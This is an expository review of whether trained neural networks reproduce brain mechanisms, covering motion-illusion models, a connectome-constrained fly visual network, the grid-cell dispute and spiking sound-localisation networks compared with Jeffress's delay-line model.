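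### Do the networks see the same illusions?

Networks that estimate optical flow have become very accurate, but their errors often differ from people's. Shin'ya Nishida's group at Kyoto University has tried to build models that also make human errors. *Modelling Human Visual Motion Processing with Trainable Motion Energy Sensing* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combines trainable motion energy filters with a second stage that links related motion signals across the image. *Machine Learning Modeling for Multi-order Human Visual Motion Processing* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds a second pathway for motion that brightness alone doesn't reveal, such as a moving patch that differs from its background only in texture. Both models reproduce the reverse-phi illusion.

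A harder test is a still image that seems to move. In the Rotating Snakes illusion, rings of repeated light and dark segments appear to turn, especially just after a small eye movement. In *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the illusion on ten motion models, including Nishida's two. They shifted the image to imitate eye movements and compared each model's flow map with the rotation people see. A score of 1 meant perfect agreement, and −1 meant rotation the wrong way.

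Nine of the ten models correctly detected real rotation, but most scored near zero on the illusion. Only the two-pathway model partly reproduced it, mainly for small shifts of grey and blue-yellow images. That model scored near zero on control images with the same segments in a different order, so the shift alone did not cause it to detect rotation. For red-green images, it often indicated rotation in the wrong direction.

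When Rosario and colleagues retrained the two-pathway model with either pathway removed, it matched human perception much less closely, although it still detected real rotation. Removing training clips of untextured objects and of objects made of shiny or transparent materials also greatly reduced the match. Two other models, including the 2023 one, matched human perception less well even when trained on the same clips. Several designs can therefore solve the ordinary task but respond differently to the illusion, and both the architecture and the training images affect how closely a model matches human perception.

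Their explanation conflicts with accounts in which ordinary motion detectors alone produce the Rotating Snakes illusion, for example because neurons respond sooner to high contrast than to low contrast. When Rosario and colleagues decoded motion from the brightness pathway alone, they found almost no rotation. This is weaker evidence against the simpler accounts than it looks, because fixed filters have the same delay at every contrast and so omit the effect those accounts depend on.

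Motion energy filters did better with the Ouchi illusion, in which a central disc of small bars seems to slide against its surroundings. Both of Nishida's models separated the disc from the background, while RAFT, a widely used engineering network without such filters, did not. Cheng, Rosario and colleagues presented the ten-model comparison, *Neural networks reveal candidate computational mechanisms underlying anomalous motion illusions*, at the Vision Sciences Society in May 2026. They reported that no model accounted well for a third illusion, central drift, in which spokes seem to creep around even when people look straight at them.

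## How much of the match the modeller supplies

Modellers choose a network's architecture and its training clips, so some of its match with a brain may come from those choices rather than from training. The fly network in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* makes it possible to separate the two. Its builders based most of the network on anatomical measurements, then trained it again with some of those measurements withheld.

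### A fly network with 734 adjustable numbers

The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1,513,231 connections. The neurons form 721 repeated columns, one for each facet of a simulated eye. Each neuron's voltage V changes according to

**τ dV/dt = −V + V<sub>rest</sub> + Σ α σ N max(0, V<sub>j</sub>) + e.**

V<sub>rest</sub> is the voltage without input, τ sets how slowly the neuron responds, and e is the light signal, which only photoreceptors receive. The sum runs over every neuron j that connects to this one. N is the number of synapses that anatomists counted in electron microscope images. σ is +1 for excitation or −1 for inhibition, which the modellers inferred mainly from the neurotransmitters each cell type produces. The strength of a single synapse, α, is unknown.

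Training sets τ and V<sub>rest</sub> for each cell type, and α for each of the 604 pairs of connected types. One very large cell type counts twice because its two parts act separately, so there are 65 × 2 + 604 = 734 free numbers. With fewer assumptions, there would be far more:

| Assumption added | Free numbers |
|---|---|
| None: any neuron may connect to any other | 2,196,421,955 |
| Neurons of the same type share their properties and connections | 3,046,355 |
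| Connections reach no further than five columns | 384,605 |
| Only the cell types that connect in the fly connect in the model | 55,185 |
| Connection strength is proportional to the synapse count | 734 |

The fly also supplies 2,355 synapse counts and 604 signs, about four fixed numbers for every one that training sets.

The networks learned to estimate motion in clips from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film for which the exact motion of every point is available. A decoder, a small network trained at the same time, converted the activity of 34 cell types into the estimate. The decoder had no memory, so the fly part of the model had to compare the images over time. The modellers also penalised silent and runaway cell types, so the task was not the only influence on the parameters.

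In their 2018 forerunner of the 2024 model, Tschopp and colleagues left less for training to discover. They delayed the inhibitory inputs to T4 by hand because recordings suggested that the cell needed a delay there. Delayed inhibition is a large part of how T4 detects motion, so they had partly built in the direction selectivity of their T4 units. They assumed the same arrangement for T5, whose wiring was not yet fully mapped, and could not reliably reproduce its direction selectivity. In the 2024 model, every cell type started with the same time constant, 50 milliseconds, and training had to find the differences.

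### Hits and misses

The modellers trained 50 networks and compared their predictions with 26 earlier studies of the fly, focusing on the ten networks with the lowest task error. The best network correctly predicted the preference for light or dark in 30 of the 32 cell types that the median prediction got right. T4 units preferred moving light edges and T5 units preferred moving dark ones. The cells that feed into them showed no preference for direction, which matches the fly.

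A direction-selective cell needs lopsided input from several columns, and 19 cell types in the model receive such input. Only 12 of them became direction-selective: the eight subtypes of T4 and T5 and four others, including TmY3. The predictions therefore depend on more than the shape of each cell's own inputs. TmY3 receives no input from other known motion-sensitive cells, so it may belong to a second motion pathway.

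The T4 units worked much as recordings suggest real T4 cells do. Excitation arrived quickly from the centre of the receptive field, and inhibition arrived later from one side. The inhibition suppressed responses to motion in the non-preferred direction, as in the Barlow-Levick detector, and nothing enhanced responses to the preferred direction. The lack of enhancement may be partly due to the modellers' design, since the model neurons add input currents and cannot multiply them.

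Among the cells with measured flash responses, the model was most clearly wrong about Tm4, a major input to T5. A small flash of light made the model's Tm4 more active, but it makes the real cell less active. Despite this error, the model's T5 units preferred the right kind of edge, using inhibition from a cell called CT1 and excitation from another called Tm9.

Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, found another mismatch with the fly by testing all 50 networks on a pattern that was not used to design them. Flies turn when they see a stationary pattern whose brightness repeatedly ramps up and then drops sharply, and this reaction depends on T4 and T5. Dhawan predicted beforehand that at least 35 of the networks would signal motion in the fly's turning direction. Only three did so for each orientation of the ramp, and none did so for both.

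### Withholding the measurements

To find out where the successes came from, the modellers built six further sets of networks with fewer constraints. Four comparisons are the most informative:

| Information from the fly | Trained on motion? | Light or dark preference | Direction selectivity | Preferred direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | Yes | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| All of it | Only the decoder | Accurate | Poor | Poor |
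| Signs and cell-to-cell connections, without synapse counts | Yes | Accurate | Accurate | Inaccurate |
| Only which cell types connect | Yes | Poor | Poor | Poor |

Every version of the model that included the signs of the connections accurately predicted cells' preferences for light or dark, with or without training. The signs explain why. Photoreceptors inhibit a cell called L1, so when the light gets brighter, L1 becomes less active and any cell it inhibits becomes more active. Changing the strengths of these connections makes the responses larger or smaller, but cannot reverse them unless the cell also receives signals through a route with the opposite sign.

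Direction selectivity depends on the timing and balance of inputs, so the networks needed training as well as wiring to reproduce it. Even with both, they needed synapse counts to predict which direction each subtype prefers.

The modellers also tried merging cell types. Treating the four T4 subtypes as one type and the four T5 subtypes as another did not worsen the predictions, because the subtypes differ in the positions of their inputs, which the model kept. Merging all the cells into excitatory, inhibitory and mixed types made the predictions about as poor as those from random parameters.

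These results count against the view that a hard task allows only one solution, at least for this task. Training added the direction selectivity, but only within a circuit whose structure had already evolved.

### The same wiring, opposite directions

In the fly, T4c responds to light edges moving upwards. When the modellers grouped the 50 networks by how their T4c units responded to film clips, they found three clusters:

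| Direction that T4c prefers | Average task error | Increase over the best cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Upwards, as in the fly | 5.297 | – |
| Downwards | 5.316 | 0.4% |
| None | 5.357 | 1.1% |

The first two clusters differ in two inhibitory cell types on opposite sides of T4c's receptive field, Mi4 on the upper side and Mi9 on the lower. In both the fly and the upward cluster, Mi4 responds to light and Mi9 to dark. A light edge moving down therefore activates Mi4 first, and the delayed inhibition reaches T4c at the same time as the excitation from the centre and cancels it. A light edge moving up excites the centre first, so the inhibition arrives too late to cancel the excitation.

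In the downward cluster, Mi4 responds to dark and Mi9 to light, so a light edge triggers the inhibition from below, which cancels the response to upward rather than downward motion. The connections, their signs and the synapse counts are the same in both clusters. Presumably Mi4 and Mi9 receive light signals by several routes with opposite signs, and the learned strengths determine which route dominates.

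All 50 networks also started training from the same parameter values. Networks apparently reached different solutions just because the modellers randomized the order of the clips and applied random flips, rotations and noise to them.

A supporter of contravariance could reasonably say that both clusters use the same algorithm, delayed inhibition from the side, in mirror image. But an explanation that names the cell types, such as that Mi4 stops T4c from responding to downward light edges, would fail in the downward cluster, where Mi4 hardly takes part in detecting light edges. The third cluster is a bigger problem for contravariance, because its networks estimate motion almost as well without a direction-selective T4c.

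The decoder helps explain why a reversed T4c affects performance so little. It is trained with the rest of the network, so it can learn to treat T4c activity as a sign of downward motion. A flexible interface can compensate for much larger mismatches. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) trained an artificial network to turn the activity of a model with a roundworm's wiring into the walking of a simulated fly.

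### Choosing between solutions

Modellers cannot reliably find the most realistic circuit by training many networks and keeping the best performers. Among the original 50, networks with lower task error predicted the tuning of T4, T5 and their inputs better, but the correlation was 0.60, which leaves nearly two thirds of the variation unexplained. Task error differed by only 0.4% between networks whose T4c cells preferred upward motion and those whose T4c cells preferred downward motion.

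*Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling* (2026) retrained sets of these networks under nominally identical conditions. The cluster with the lowest error did not reliably match the measured tuning, and small differences in performance could change the clusters' ranking. Task error is therefore a weak guide to which solution the fly uses, and the best cluster in the original set matched the fly partly by luck.

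Recordings are a better guide. Keeping only the networks whose T4c prefers upward motion also selects for the right preferences in Mi4 and Mi9. *From Connectome to Computation*, a thesis on the model, reports that a few such measurements were enough to pick out the correct predictions. Dhawan cites a more general 2025 result by Beiran and Litwin-Kumar that wiring often doesn't determine a network's activity, but recordings from a small, well-chosen set of neurons can determine it.

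*Graph Neural Networks Recover Interpretable Circuit Models from Neural Activity* (2026) worked in the opposite direction, recovering the connections and dynamics of a fly network with 13,741 neurons from its simulated activity. It also correctly predicted the effects of removing connections. Neural activity can apparently identify a mechanism that task performance alone does not determine.

Damage also affects the 50 networks differently. When Dhawan silenced the output of all T4 and T5 cells, 40 networks passed a motion test on at most two of eight film clips. The other ten passed on more, so they must have relied partly on other cells. Dhawan then searched each network for a small set of cell types that could maintain its T4 and T5 tuning by themselves, and found one in only half of the networks. A study of a single network could have reached either conclusion about which cells matter.

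One possible defence is that only a very good motion estimator has to work like the fly. If so, these networks were not good enough to test the idea. On a common set of clips, the ten fly networks that Dhawan tested had an average error of 1,133, compared with 1,210 for always answering that nothing moves. The measure weights large errors heavily, but a 6% improvement is still small. An ordinary convolutional network with the same number of adjustable parameters and none of the fly's wiring had an error of 1,099, and one with about a million parameters had an error of 1,029. The fly networks may even have had an advantage, since their training probably included some of the test clips.

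The fly's wiring may have advantages largely unrelated to accuracy. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) compared it with randomised wirings on several visual tasks. The most accurate wirings had more long-range connections than the fly's. Among wirings with the same total length and mix of short and long connections as the fly's, the real wiring did best, but only slightly. Long connections carry no penalty in a simulated network, so training alone does not favour the fly's compromise between accuracy and wiring length.

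### What changes without a connectome

Most trained networks have no anatomical measurements to restrict them, and most have much denser connections than the fly's visual system. In a simulation that shows how much density matters, the modellers trained networks with six hidden layers of 128 units to recognise handwritten digits, and treated these as "brains" whose wiring an anatomist could measure. They then trained a second network on the same task, with the same connections and signs but random initial strengths, and compared corresponding units.

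The median correlation between the responses of corresponding units was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed and 0.38 when 80% did. When training also used rough measurements of connection strength, the median stayed above 0.9 at every connection density, although the training penalised departures from those measurements.

The mechanisms probably differed less than the score of 0.38 suggests. The simulation compared units by position, whereas Huang and colleagues looked for the best pairing, so reordering the units would lower the simulation's score even if the mechanisms were the same. Units are easier to reorder in a dense layer, because sparse wiring distinguishes each unit by its connections.

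Explanations are harder to transfer between a brain and a network when the network's units don't correspond to known cell types. Without a connectome to label the units, a researcher has to find one that resembles T4c and then show that it has comparable inputs. Even with identical wiring, T4c could prefer opposite directions, so a unit's resemblance to T4c is weak evidence that its inputs are also similar.

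An ordinary network has an advantage over a fly in that every weight is available, so researchers don't have to guess the strength of a synapse or choose between 50 candidate circuits. The fly results are a reason not to infer a mechanism from the task, but researchers can still look for it directly.

### The dispute over grid cells

Networks trained to navigate have no connectome, and researchers have argued for years about whether their resemblance to the brain comes from the task. Grid cells, in the brain's medial entorhinal cortex, fire whenever an animal reaches any of several places that form a triangular lattice. They are grouped into modules, and the cells in a module have lattices with nearly the same spacing and orientation, but shifted relative to one another. A rodent has several modules with different spacings.

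Many neuroscientists think grid cells help with path integration, or keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements. Several groups, including Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019) in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, reported grid-like units in networks trained to do this. These results looked like a striking case of convergence between trained networks and the brain.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), tested how often networks trained to track position develop grid-like units. They trained more than 11,000 networks, with different architectures, optimisers and output formats, to report the position of a simulated animal in a box 2.2 metres wide from its velocity. Most learned to report the position to within 10 cm, but few developed grid-like units, even though a single high-scoring unit was enough for a network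 to count.

Whether lattices appeared depended on the output format. Some networks were trained to output coordinates. Others had output units that imitated place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire at particular places. Each of these units was trained to produce a bump of activity around its preferred place, either plain or surrounded by a ring of negative values. Only one version of the ringed target reliably produced lattices above the level of filtered noise.

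A short calculation shows how such a target can produce a lattice. Take a bump of width σ and subtract a bump twice as wide with the same total. The strength of waves with wavelength 2π/k in the result is proportional to

exp(−σ²k²/2) − exp(−2σ²k²).

The plain bump has only the first term, and its strongest component is k = 0, which doesn't vary across the box. The difference is zero at k = 0 and largest at a wavelength of about 6.5σ, or 78 cm when σ = 12 cm. A network that must reproduce many such targets with limited resources benefits from representing waves of that length. If its units can't have negative activity, the waves tend to combine into a triangular lattice.

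The designer's choice of σ therefore sets the spacing of the grid. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that the spacing grew with σ and found that almost every network had only one spacing. They also trained networks on closely related ringed targets, in the range where theory allowed lattices. Of 1,086 runs, one did better than the original target, but two repeats with different random seeds did not. When the targets varied in size and had several preferred places, as real place cells do, the networks tracked position just as accurately but developed no grid cells.

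### The replies

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that in these results grid cells appeared under exactly the conditions their theory predicted. They later restated the original claim in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, whose highlights attribute the grids to path integration with nonnegative activity.

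Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, replied that this was a theory of the targets rather than of path integration. The same targets can produce grid-like units in a network that receives no velocity input. Sorscher and colleagues had shown that grids were robust for σ between 11 and 13 cm, while Schaeffer and colleagues had varied σ from 8 to 20 cm and seen the grids disappear. Repeating the test with 4,096 units instead of 1,024 gave the same result.

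Sorscher and colleagues released code in which plain bumps led to square lattices. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the lattices depended on a high rate of dropout, which switches off random units during training, and on the learning rate and optimiser. Changing any of these settings removed the lattices but left the position estimates accurate.

The critics are right that path integration alone is not enough, but Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, identify something it does contribute. Models that only encode position can produce triangular lattices, but their units fall into two groups with orientations 30° apart, unlike the cells in a real module. Adding path integration gives the lattices the same orientation. They are then shifted copies of one another, so the same step always moves activity from one given cell to another, wherever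 the animal is, and the network needs only one rule for updating its position.

According to Dorrell and Whittington, several modules appear only when the objective also stops rewarding a network for separating places it can already tell apart. If the network has more neurons than places to represent, however, the best code consists of place cells whatever the task. The modeller's choice of network size can therefore also determine whether a match appears.

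A referee of Dorrell and Whittington's review objected that modellers can't adjust parameters until grid cells appear and then use the result as evidence of what grid cells are for. Dorrell and Whittington replied that it is acceptable for a theory to be correct only for certain parameters, provided that its supporters search widely and report the range. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it weakens the evidence from any single network. If a feature appears in only a small part of the range, and researchers looked for that part to get the feature, its appearance is not very surprising.

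High prediction scores did not settle the dispute either. Networks trained with the ringed targets had predicted recordings from the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did, even though the networks had few grid cells and only one grid spacing. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that these networks scored well because their activity was more varied, so a weighted sum of it could fit a wider range of responses. They based this on a correlation across a few architectures and called the evidence preliminary.

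Even the networks that develop a proper module do not seem to work like the brain. Measured connections support the leading model of the entorhinal cortex, in which some grid cells also prefer a direction of movement and push activity from one grid cell to the next. Dorrell and Whittington report that in standard trained networks, units that fire in parallel stripes do the path integration, and the network can work without its grid cells. An explanation of how these networks navigate based on their grid cells would therefore be wrong, even though those cells resemble the brain's.

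In a network that estimates motion or locates sounds, the modeller's choice of output format may account for part of the match, as the wiring may in the fly model. The network can give the same answer as coordinates, as activity in a row of direction-tuned units or as a pair of opposing signals, and each format may favour different hidden units. Retraining the network with another format that works equally well would show which of the units resembling known neurons depend on that choice.

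## Whether networks trained to locate sounds use delays and coincidence detection

*Spiking neural network models of sound localisation via a massively collaborative process* reports that the units of a network trained to locate sounds had almost the opposite tuning to those in Jeffress's circuit of delay lines and coincidence detectors. Jeffress's circuit is so simple that the network might have been expected to rediscover it. The work was done by Collaborative Modelling of the Brain (COMOB), a research project open to anyone interested, which grew out of a 2022 tutorial on spiking neural networks. The tutorial's organisers chose sound localisation because they thought it would require precisely timed spikes.

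### A small network that compares phases

*Spiking Neural Network Models of Interaural Time Difference Extraction* (Ghosh, Habashy and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of spiking units, which send brief all-or-nothing pulses as neurons do. Each incoming spike raises or lowers a unit's voltage by the weight of the connection, and this change then leaks away. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the unit fires and its voltage returns to zero.

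Ordinary gradient descent fails on spiking units because a tiny change to a weight usually doesn't change the spikes, so the slope of the error is zero. Surrogate gradient descent solves this by calculating the slopes as if the threshold were a smooth curve.

Each trial used a 50 Hz tone lasting 100 milliseconds, with an interaural phase difference (IPD) between −90° and 90°. For each ear, 100 input units imitated the auditory nerve. Their firing rates rose and fell with the tone, following

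**600 × [(1 + sin θ)/2]²** spikes per second,

where θ is the phase of the tone at that ear plus a fixed delay. The delays ranged from 0° to 90° across the 100 units. The modellers therefore supplied the delays, and training could only choose among them by giving some inputs more weight than others.

Eight hidden units received all 200 inputs and passed their spikes to 12 output units, each representing a 15° range of IPDs. The most active output unit gave the answer. (The paper counts 896 weights, but that leaves out one ear. The stated sizes imply 200 × 8 + 8 × 12 = 1,696.)

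The COMOB Project's *Analysing performance and solutions as time constants change* reports that the trained network chose the correct range on 82.6% of test trials, compared with 8.3% for guessing. The network's average error was 2.6°, measured between the middles of the correct and chosen ranges. If all the mistakes, made on 17.4% of trials, were off by one 15° range, the average error would be 2.6°, so almost every mistake must have been off by a single range. Measured from the true IPD, the average error would be at least 3.75°, the average distance from a point in a 15° range to its middle.

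The task also differs from real hearing because it includes delays longer than a human head can produce. At 50 Hz, an IPD of 90° is a delay of 5 milliseconds, but the longest delay that a human head produces is about 0.66 milliseconds, or 12°. The IPDs for all natural directions would therefore fall into the middle two of the 12 ranges.

### Why the network seemed to detect coincidences

A unit's membrane time constant sets how quickly its voltage leaks away. After 5 milliseconds, 8% of a spike's effect remains if the time constant is 2 milliseconds, and 78% remains if it is 20 milliseconds. Only the faster unit needs its inputs to arrive close together, which makes it a better coincidence detector.

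In *Optimizing membrane time constant*, Friedenberger trained versions of the network with time constants from 2 to 29 milliseconds and found that those with shorter time constants were more accurate. This looked like evidence of coincidence detection.

But a fast membrane also helps a unit that only follows firing rates, because the membrane's leak acts as a low-pass filter, like the delay stage of the correlator. At 20 Hz, the frequency of the tone Friedenberger's networks received, a membrane with a time constant of 2 milliseconds preserves 97% of the rise and fall in its input, while one with a time constant of 29 milliseconds preserves 26%. A slow unit therefore loses most of the information about phase, whether or not it depends on coincidences.

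Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea more directly by replacing the trained network's spikes with smoothly varying firing rates. They kept the trained weights and calculated each unit's firing rate from its input, using a standard formula for leaky units. The rate-only version reproduced the hidden units' tuning almost exactly and the output units' tuning fairly well, so the network did not depend on the timing of individual spikes.

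### Hidden units with a least preferred phase

A cell in Jeffress's array fires most at one particular delay. The trained hidden units instead fired rapidly at most IPDs and slowed down around one, which Ghosh and colleagues call the "least preferred" phase. The units' least preferred phases were spread evenly across the range. Training reliably produced tuning curves of the same shapes, but which unit had which phase was random.

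Each output unit responded most strongly at its own interaural phase difference (IPD), because it received strong inhibition from the hidden units whose responses dipped near that IPD, and excitation from others. At that IPD, the inhibiting hidden units fired less, so the inhibition fell away.

For example, suppose the network had three hidden units with dips at −60°, 0° and 60°, each firing at 50 spikes per second at its dip and 150 otherwise. Each output unit adds the rates of the two hidden units that don't match it and subtracts twice the rate of the one that does. For an IPD of 0°, the middle output unit gets 150 + 150 − 100 = 200 and the others get 150 + 50 − 300 = −100, so the network correctly answers 0°.

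A Jeffress-like version would have hidden units that fire at 150 spikes per second at their preferred IPD and 50 otherwise, each driving its own output unit. Both versions answer correctly when intact, but deleting the middle hidden unit affects them very differently:

| True IPD | Dips, middle unit deleted | Peaks, middle unit deleted |
|---|---|---|
| −60° | Answers 0° | Answers −60° |
| 0° | Answers 0° | Answers −60° or 60° |
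| 60° | Answers 0° | Answers 60° |

In the network with dips, deleting the unit has the same effect as having it signal its own phase constantly, so the network always answers 0°, whereas the Jeffress-like network never does. With eight overlapping units the errors would be milder, but an explanation based on Jeffress's model would still predict the wrong kind of error.

COMOB participants deleted hidden units one at a time in an early version of the network. They recorded that some units never fired and that removing these did no harm.

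### Cancellation instead of coincidence

Ghosh and colleagues compare the trained network's strategy to equalisation-cancellation, a theory that Nathaniel Durlach proposed in 1963 to explain how two ears help people hear a faint sound in noise. According to the theory, the brain first adjusts the signal from one ear so that the noise matches in both, then subtracts one signal from the other. This cancels the noise but leaves a sound that comes from a different direction.

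The same operation can find the direction of a single tone. If the tone has an IPD of α, a unit that shifts one ear's signal by a phase ψ and subtracts the other's produces a sine wave of amplitude 2|sin((α − ψ)/2)|. This is zero when ψ equals α, so the shift that minimizes the amplitude gives the IPD. A unit that adds the signals instead produces a wave of amplitude 2|cos((α − ψ)/2)|, which is largest when ψ equals α.

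If the unit then replaces negative values with zero, its average output is the height divided by π:

| Mismatch between α and ψ | Unit that subtracts | Unit that adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0.64 |
| 15° | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| 30° | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 60° | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 90° | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The subtracting unit has a dip, like the trained ones, and its output changes fastest near that dip, while the adding unit's output barely changes near its peak. Random variation in spike count is also smallest when a unit fires slowly. These two effects could explain why training favours dips, although the flanks of a peak also provide information. Ghosh and colleagues suspected that the tuning reduces the effect of random spiking, but did not pursue the idea.

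For a pure tone of fixed loudness, coincidence and cancellation provide much the same information. If L is one ear's signal and R is the other's after a delay, then

(L − R)² = L² + R² − 2LR.

The averages of L² and R² don't depend on the delay, so the average squared difference is smallest at the delay where the average product is largest. Two circuits can solve the same problem but respond differently to damage, as with the correlator and the motion energy model.

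Ghosh and colleagues also reduced the network to a six-parameter model. Three parameters describe the hidden units' tuning (the baseline rate, the depth of the dip and its width), and three describe the pattern of weights from the hidden units to the outputs. The simplified model's output tuning was very close to the original's.

This account explains well how the output units get their peaks, but it assumes the dips. It replaces the 1,600 weights from the inputs with a formula for their result, without explaining how the weights produce it. The COMOB Project's analysis separated the two ears' contributions but found nothing clear, so the comparison with equalisation-cancellation remains tentative for that stage.

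Ghosh and colleagues write that the six-parameter model doesn't obviously correspond to anything known in the auditory system. But the lateral superior olive, a part of the mammalian brainstem that their paper describes, is at least loosely similar. Its cells receive excitation from one ear and inhibition from the other, and they fire unless the two coincide. However, the lateral superior olive mainly compares loudness, and its cells' response rises gradually as the sound's direction changes from one side to the other, without a row of evenly spaced dips. If the modellers had been looking for this nucleus instead of Jeffress's array, they might have reported a partial match.

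### Random spikes and excitatory inputs

The inputs may also explain why the network lacked coincidence detectors. Each input unit fired as a Poisson process, so its chance of firing at any moment depended on the tone but not on when it or any other unit had last fired. The exact spike times therefore carried no information beyond the firing rates. The network also had only one spiking layer, so no later layer could use timing that an earlier one had created. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the network was bound not to use coincidence detection, and say they realised this late in the project.

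The argument rules out codes based on exact patterns of spikes, but not a Jeffress array. If two inputs fire randomly at rates proportional to 1 + sin θ, their spikes still coincide three times as often when the rates are in step as when they are half a cycle apart. *Spike-Timing-Based Computation in Sound Localization* (2010) describes coincidence detection on random inputs as cross-correlation. Its own model instead uses precise spike trains, and its neurons fire when their inputs are similar in both level and timing.

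A variant of the trained network supports this objection. The COMOB Project's *Sound localisation with excitatory-only inputs surrogate gradient descent* describes a network with the same kind of random inputs but only positive weights. Its hidden units gave the most weight to inputs from the two ears with related delays, which suggests coincidence detection. But the network chose the right range on only 51.2% of trials, with an average error of 9.0°.

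The modellers' choice of delays probably helped produce this Jeffress-like solution. Two oscillations cancel when added only if they are half a cycle apart. Because the delays within each ear covered a quarter of a cycle, positive weights could align the two ears' signals at any IPD in the range, but could put them half a cycle apart only at the extremes of −90° and 90°. Without inhibition, peaks were therefore almost the only kind of tuning available in the middle of the range.

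This network differed from the main one in several other ways. It had 30 hidden units and a slower membrane, and its tone was 20 Hz. A fairer comparison comes from the COMOB Project's *Dales law*, whose title refers to the principle that a neuron usually either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them. It trained three networks under each of three conditions:

| Units allowed to inhibit | Average accuracy |
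|---|---|
| Half of the input units and half of the hidden units | 71% |
| Half of the hidden units only | 49% |
| Half of the input units only | 69% |

Inhibition mattered between the inputs and the hidden units, where a cancellation strategy would need it. With only three networks per condition, the difference between 71% and 69% means little, but the drop to 49% is clear.

On this task, the more accurate networks resembled Jeffress's array less. This is evidence against the idea that good performance produces the textbook circuit. It is weaker evidence against the view that hard tasks force one solution, because comparing the phases of a single pure tone is easy.

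Ghosh and colleagues point out that inhibition is important in mammals too. When experimenters blocked inhibition in the medial superior olive of gerbils, cells that normally prefer sounds from the opposite side responded most to sounds from straight ahead. Losing inhibition is harmful in both the gerbils and the networks, but the two cases are only loosely comparable. The gerbils lost inhibition after their circuits had developed, whereas the networks had to learn without it. Inhibition also shifts the peak of the cells' response in the gerbil, while in the trained network it probably creates a dip.

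The project also included a brainstem model built by hand rather than trained. By changing how quickly excitation and inhibition faded, the modellers made cells respond most strongly to sounds 15°, 30°, 45° or 90° to one side. When they removed the inhibition, all four peaks moved to the centre, as in the gerbil experiments. Cells can therefore prefer different directions without having axons of different lengths.

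### Letting the network learn its delays

In the main network, training could only choose among ready-made delays. Ghosh and colleagues also tried two methods that adjust the delays themselves.

The simpler method shifts each spike train by a learnable amount. The delays were fixed for one ear and learnable for the other, and the model had no adjustable weights. Its outputs represented 36 interaural phase differences (IPDs), 5° apart. Training spread the delays from a single value into a series resembling a delay line. However, each output unit was designed to measure the squared difference between its two inputs, so cancellation was built in. A unit could recognise its IPD only by learning a suitable delay, which made a series of delays almost inevitable.

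This model also performed poorly. It chose the correct IPD 11.8% of the time, compared with 2.8% for guessing. Its average error was 19.1°; always answering 0° would give about 45°. The other method learned weights and delays together and had an error of 4.2° with 12 output ranges. Its hidden units received excitation and inhibition from different inputs at different delays, whereas Jeffress's detectors need only excitation.

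Delay lines can also develop without an error signal. Ghosh and colleagues describe a 2001 model by Richard Kempter, Christian Leibold and others, in which a map of time differences like the barn owl's emerges from a local learning rule. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens if its input arrives just before the receiving neuron fires and weakens if it arrives just after. If a neuron receives inputs with different delays, those that tend to arrive together make it fire and become stronger, while the rest weaken. In the 2001 model, changes at one synapse also spread along the axon to others, which helps neighbouring neurons form an orderly map.

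This kind of learning favours coincidences directly, because inputs that arrive together make the neuron fire. Gradient descent favours whatever reduces the error, and inhibition reduced it more than coincidence detection did. If owls acquire their delay lines through a learning rule that favours coincidences, the map may result as much from how neurons learn as from the demands of locating sounds.

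Gradient descent can nevertheless find solutions that depend on spike timing. In *Beyond Rate Coding*, Yu, Sun and Goodman (2025) trained spiking networks on artificial tasks in which the average firing rate was of little or no use. The networks had to recognise the interval between two spikes from one input, the interval between spikes from different inputs, or which two of three groups of inputs were active together. They reached close to 100% accuracy on each task when the signals were clean.

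In the task with three groups, the spike counts were random, as in a Poisson process. This is further evidence that a network can detect which inputs are active together even when spiking is random. But the groups switched on and off in windows of 200 time steps, so their coincidences were much coarser than those that help locate a sound.

Yu and colleagues then used recordings of spoken words, converted into spikes by a simulated cochlea. They discarded spikes until each input had the same number in every recording, leaving only timing to distinguish the words:

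| Recordings | Guessing | Without learned delays | With learned delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 5% | 23% | 48% |
| Spoken commands | 2.8% | 15% | 33% |

The delays added at most 0.5% to the number of adjustable parameters. Yu and colleagues shifted the spikes to test what kind of timing the networks used. Moving all of an input's spikes by the same random amount, which changes only their timing relative to other inputs, disrupted the networks with delays more than moving each spike independently did. Playing the words backwards also harmed the networks with delays more than those without. Networks with delays therefore seem to compare timing across inputs and depend on the order of events.

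These results make it unlikely that the sound-locating network ignored spike timing because of its training method. Its inputs and its freedom to use inhibition are better explanations.

### Which code is best depends on the head

Whether a network uses Jeffress's code depends on two sets of weights. Those from the inputs to the hidden units determine which delays the hidden units respond to, and those from the hidden units to the outputs determine how the network turns those responses into an answer. Theorists have studied both.

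In 2004, Nicol Harper and David McAlpine calculated which preferred delays would let a population of noisy neurons represent the natural range of interaural time differences most accurately. For small heads and low-frequency sounds, the best arrangement was two groups of neurons with preferred delays outside that range, as in the hemispheric code. For larger heads and higher frequencies, it was neurons with preferred delays spread evenly across the range, as in Jeffress's array.

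If a neuron's response to a tone follows a cosine of the delay between the ears, the response changes fastest a quarter of a cycle away from its peak. At 500 Hz, a quarter of a cycle is 0.5 milliseconds, while a gerbil's head produces delays of only up to about 0.12 milliseconds. A neuron whose response changes fastest for sounds near straight ahead must therefore have its peak at roughly four times the largest natural delay. One group of such neurons on each side is enough to cover the natural range.

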